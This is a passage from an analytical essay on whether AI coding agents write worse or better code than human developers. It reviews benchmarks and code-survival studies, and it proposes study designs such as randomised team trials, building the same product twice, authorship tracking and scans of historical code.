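Results such as Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) suggest that AI is catching up with good human developers. Every, a media company that also makes software, had models redesign the crash-prone live-editing system of a real product. Two senior engineers given the same task scored 89 and 96. Opus 4.7, from April 2026, scored 33.5; Opus 4.8, six weeks later, scored 63; and Fable 5, in June, scored 91. If progress is that fast, most of the studies in the first table describe agents that nobody would choose today, and their findings about extra bugs and complexity could soon be out of date. The benchmark covers only one codebase, but the fall in verbosity on SlopCodeBench also suggests that models are improving.

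One counterargument is that a team with a better model will give it larger tasks and check the results less carefully. Suppose an old model leaves 10 faults per thousand lines, its changes average 50 lines, and reviewers catch 60% of the faults. The average change then reaches users with 0.2 faults. A new model leaves only 5 faults per thousand lines, but its changes average 200 lines, and reviewers, who are tired or trust it more, catch only 20% of the faults. The average change now reaches users with 0.8 faults. The shipped code still has 4 faults per thousand lines, and each change has four times as many faults as before.

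Several findings make this plausible. Kodus found that the median PR doubled in length between January 2025 and May 2026, and Faros found that teams using more AI merged more changes without review. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of agents' merged bug fixes, found that PR size explained most of the apparent differences in quality between agents. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, lists the developer's expertise and the way the task is specified among the main influences on quality, so a better model improves only one of several influences.

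But there is little direct evidence that tasks grow *because* models improve. Hua found that after an upgrade, PR descriptions did not get longer or mention more files, and they were no more likely to announce a new feature. A week may be too short for habits to change. Hua's own explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a stronger model would not make shipped code much better or worse until people trusted it with harder work.

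### Changing only the model

Researchers would have to keep the tasks and the review the same and change only the model to separate the two explanations. Each existing measure does part of this. Sonar and SlopCodeBench keep the tasks the same but have no reviewers. Hua's suspension changed the model for the same people, but they chose their own tasks and mostly approved their own work.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tests every model on the same tasks and by the same standard of review. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects defined what they would accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that graders apply these criteria, along with hidden tests, to fixes for 150 real problems, and that a fix scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. Cognition has since moved to version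 2.0, though, and scores can show a trend across models only if all the models took the same version.

Such a benchmark would still need to be compared with records of the code teams release. If new models did much better under fixed review but released code failed as often as before, the likely reason would be that teams were giving the models larger tasks or reviewing their code less. If benchmark results and released code both improved, the older findings would be out of date.

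## What studies could settle the question

Tracking benchmark results alongside released code could show whether newer models have made older findings outdated, but it would not explain why researchers who follow agents' code for months disagree. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines of code last about as long as people's, while *Will It Survive?* found that they last longer.

### Why studies of agents' code disagree

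In November 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, reanalyzed the data from their earlier paper, *Will It Survive?*, to test how much the answer depends on the method. It followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged PRs had added to 215 GitHub projects. It listed nine choices involved in such a study, such as how to follow a line through later edits, which files to leave out, and whether to compare agents with people within each project or across all projects. It then combined the options that affect survival into 88 analyses.

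Half of the analyses covered agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot. In 24 of these 44 analyses, the agents' lines lasted longer than human lines, in 19 there was no significant difference, and in one the agents' lines were changed sooner. The method affected the size of the difference but hardly ever its direction.

The other half covered Devin, a tool that people give whole tasks, and the results there depended on the statistical method. Of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across all projects, 15 found that Devin's lines were changed sooner when each line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 did when the calculation allowed for lines in the same repository changing together.

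Suppose Devin has written 1,000 lines in each of ten projects, and a developer in one project reformats every file. A calculation that treats lines as independent counts this as 1,000 separate signs that Devin's code doesn't last, although it was one decision. Rahman and colleagues found that this mistake made the margins of error about 50 times too narrow. The three remaining results are no more than chance would produce.

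Other choices changed the estimate itself. The table shows Devin's hazard ratio. A ratio above 1 means that Devin's lines were changed sooner than human-written lines.

| How the team counted | Devin's hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Every line, including third-party and generated files | 0.39 |
| Those files removed, each line counted once | 0.90 |
| Those files removed, each PR counted once | 1.19 |
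| Those files removed, each block of adjacent lines counted once | 1.56 |
| Those files removed, each line counted once, one huge PR dropped | 1.42 |

Human PRs contained nearly all of the third-party and generated lines, which made human code look short-lived because projects replace such files wholesale. One huge PR contained 42% of Devin's lines, and developers had changed only 4.8% of those lines. Devin's code lasted slightly longer than human code with that PR included but changed about 40% sooner without it, though neither result was statistically significant.

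Comparing code only within the same project removes many of these distortions, and none of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code this way found a difference. But just 31 projects contained both, so the analyses could have detected only differences of roughly threefold or more.

The re-analysis also weakens Xia and Miller's finding that agents' lines need more corrective changes. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data and found a hazard ratio for corrective changes of 0.68 when keyword rules sorted the commits and 1.37 when language models did, neither of them significant. Xia and Miller's result may still be right, because their sorting agreed well with human readers in a check of 100 commits, while the keyword rules agreed poorly.

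Studies also differ in what they measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on AI assistants and developers' productivity and found 187 different measures, of which a typical study used about five. Developers' impressions were more positive than objective measurements. Research on code quality has the same problem. Researchers in both fields could reduce it by choosing their measures before they see the data or by publishing the results for every reasonable measure.

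### Randomising whole teams

The most direct test would be for a large company to randomly assign half its teams to use AI freely and the other half not to use it at all, then track their code for two years. Random assignment should even out differences in skill and in the kind of product, so a clear gap in failures would be an effect of AI. The company would assign whole teams rather than individual developers because AI also affects people who don't use it, for example by giving reviewers more to read. Two years would allow time for code to become harder to change. The researchers would count failures per feature delivered, since AI changes the number of lines and pull requests.

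The trial would still not compare AI with human developers of the past. The teams without AI would be working in codebases that already contain AI-written code, and some of their members would be out of practice at coding without AI. The trial's two years would also span several generations of models, so the result would describe a mixture of tools, some obsolete by the end.

The trial would have to be very large. Suppose teams revert 10% of changes with AI and 11.5% without, a gap slightly wider than the one Google found between AI-generated and human changes. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of independent changes needed in each group is then about

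n = 7.85 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.115 × 0.885] / (0.115 − 0.10)² ≈ 6,700,

where 7.85 is a constant that reflects those two risks.

Changes by the same team aren't independent, because some teams revert far more than others. A within-team correlation of 0.05 would mean that teams' true revert rates typically differ from the average by about 7 percentage points. If each team contributes 100 changes, the study then needs 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times as many changes as it would if they were independent, or about 40,000 changes from 400 teams per group. With six people per team, 2,400 developers would have to work without AI for two years.

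Following more changes from each team hardly helps, because the differences between teams remain. Even with 1,000 changes per team, the trial would need about 340 teams per group. Adjusting for each team's revert rate from the year before could more than halve that number, if those rates are stable. Detecting a larger effect, such as a difference between 10% and 15%, would take only about 40 teams per group.

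### Developers who won't work without AI

METR has already struggled to find people willing to give up AI for a smaller trial. In August 2025 it began a follow-up to an earlier trial of how AI affects developers' speed. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but concluded that the results were unreliable.

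More developers than before refused to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

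METR thinks the missing people and tasks made AI look less helpful than it is. For code quality, the bias could make AI look better or worse. Developers may have held back routine jobs that agents do well, or large ones in which an agent would have added a lot of untidy code. Some participants told METR that the quality of their finished work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they had used AI.

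Randomly assigning AI access by developer would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but METR expects that more developers would refuse to take part and that real effects would be harder to detect. Random assignment by team could be even harder to arrange, since one unwilling member might keep a whole team out. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, but these can't show what happens to code over two years.

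Companies could instead randomise rules or tools that developers would accept. They could require human review of every agent's change on half the teams, limit the length of pull requests, or give teams different models. These trials wouldn't compare AI with human programmers, but they would test whether good practice protects quality. Surveys and studies of instruction files can't separate the effect of a practice from the kind of team that adopts it.

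### Building the same product twice

In another design, some teams build a product with AI and others build the same product without it. New developers then make the same series of changes to each version, without knowing whether it was built with AI. Because every version has the same features, wordier code counts against the team that wrote it if it slows the new developers down. The *Echoes of AI* experiment used this design for one small feature and one later change.

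Researchers in Norway have already run a similar study with human teams. *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) describes how four companies independently built the same web-based information system from one 11-page specification. Each team had two developers and a project manager, and the teams had similar experience and used the same programming language.

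After the systems went into use, the companies' severity-weighted defect scores still ranged from 10 to 31. An AI-built version that scored 20 would look better than one company's work and worse than another's, so comparing a single pair of products proves very little. The standard deviation was nearly half the average. If that spread is typical, researchers would need about 15 versions on each side to detect a 50% drop in defects and nearly 60 to detect a 25% drop. These figures are rough because they are based on only four companies.

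Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, later hired six developers to maintain the four systems, which ranged from 4,983 to 26,679 lines of Java. Each developer made the same three changes to two of the systems, over three to four weeks in total, while a program recorded the time spent on each file. After adjusting for a file's size and the number of changes made to it, the researchers found that none of the 12 kinds of code smell was associated with more work. These two factors accounted for almost all of the variation the model explained.

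This result is a reason not to use code smells as a stand-in for maintenance cost, as many studies of AI-written code do. Smells could still do some harm, though. If a smell forces a developer to change a file more often, adjusting for the number of changes hides part of its effect.

Hiring professional teams to build many versions of a system would be expensive, but agents can build extra versions cheaply. Instead of hiring new teams, researchers could give agents the Norwegian specification and compare the results with the four existing human-built systems, which date from before AI assistants. That would be a rare comparison with human developers of the past, although with four human versions, researchers could detect only a large difference.

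### Recording authorship and tracing failures

A company that can't run a trial can record whether a person or AI wrote each line, as Google does, and later check which lines fail. Tran and colleagues gave each submitted line an AI share, such as 70% AI-written, and assigned each warning the AI share of the lines it covered. Better records would also separate completion tools from agents and include the model and the type of task.

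To link the records to failures, the company would trace each incident to the change that fixed it, and from there to the lines that caused it. This would show whether AI-written lines fail more often than human lines written at the same company in the same months. The study requires changes to editors and incident reports, but developers give up nothing, so it is much cheaper than a trial. However, it must begin before anyone writes the code.

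Developers still choose which work to give to AI, so a difference in failures could come from the tasks. Tracing also misses faults caused by missing code. If the shop starts shipping to Spain and nobody writes a surcharge for heavy parcels, there is no faulty line to attribute to anyone.

Without such records, researchers have to guess. Rahman and colleagues examined 200 PRs from their human group and estimated that an AI tool had written the code or the description in 5.5% of them. Any AI use that left no trace would raise that figure. In a separate sample of 325 agent PRs, they judged that people had made the substantive changes in 6.2%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one PR can also combine a person's outline, generated code and tests, and later repairs by hand. It describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers couldn't reliably recognise machine-generated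 code.

An alternative is to use software that detects AI-written code, as *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) did on yearly snapshots of eight projects from 2021 to 2025. But detectors can mistake a lot of human code for AI-written code, as the one in *AI Code in the Wild* did, and these errors could hide a real difference in quality.

### Scanning past code at the same age

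None of these designs measures much of the human baseline from before 2021. To measure it, researchers could run one version of one analysis tool on code from many past years, always at the same age. For example, they could scan code written in 2012 as it stood at the end of 2013, and code written in 2025 as it stood at the end of 2026. Comparing code at the same age keeps older code from looking better because of years of repair. Using the same tool and rules avoids the problem in Coverity's reports, where new checks made code look worse.

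*A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski, 2019) came close to this. It ran the analysis tool PMD on the history of 54 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation, covering 112,266 commits between 2001 and 2017. The number of warnings kept rising, but warnings per line fell. Most of the large changes concerned style, such as brace use and variable naming, so the fall is weak evidence that programs worked better. But it suggests that some measures were improving before AI-assisted programming.

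*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 long-lived Java and Python projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026, using copies from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. Complexity, bugs and security showed no consistent change, but code smells per line were lower in 2026, after agents had started work on the projects. The decline could be due to agents, or it could continue the trend that Trautsch and colleagues found. The projects were five years older in 2026 than in 2021, and most of the code in a long-lived project may predate the agents. Marchezan and colleagues also had no record of who used AI before agents began leaving signatures.

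Scanning old code needs little more than computing time and a few researchers, but many old commits no longer compile, often because the libraries they needed have changed or disappeared. Trautsch and colleagues chose PMD partly because it reads source code without compiling it. Old code may also score worse under today's rules because it doesn't follow conventions that didn't yet exist. Even a perfect series of measurements would cover mostly open-source projects and couldn't show why quality had changed.

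### What each view predicts

The trial of whole teams could test the first three views in the table below, but the researchers would have to sort teams by their failure rate before the trial starts. If AI makes strong teams better and weak teams worse, the two effects could cancel out in the average, and AI would wrongly appear to make no difference. If AI lowered the revert rate by 1.5 points in the stronger half and raised it by 1.5 points in the weaker half, a trial of about 800 teams in total could detect the split. If the effect differed between the halves by only 1.5 points instead of 3, researchers would need about four times as many teams.

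The fourth view needs a different test, in which the strongest agents make the same changes to tidy and tangled versions of one product.

| View | Result it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI lowers average quality | After two years, teams with AI have more failures per feature, and new maintainers take longer to change their code | Teams with AI have no more failures per feature, and their code is as quick to change |
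| AI raises average quality | Teams with AI have fewer failures per feature, and their code is quicker to change | Teams with AI end up with worse code, even when they have good tests and set aside time for clean-up |
| It depends on the team | AI improves teams that had low failure rates before the trial and harms teams that had high ones | AI moves both kinds of team in the same direction |
| Internal quality matters less now | Agents change the tangled version as cheaply and safely as the tidy one | Agents spend more or break more on the tangled version, and the gap doesn't shrink with newer models |
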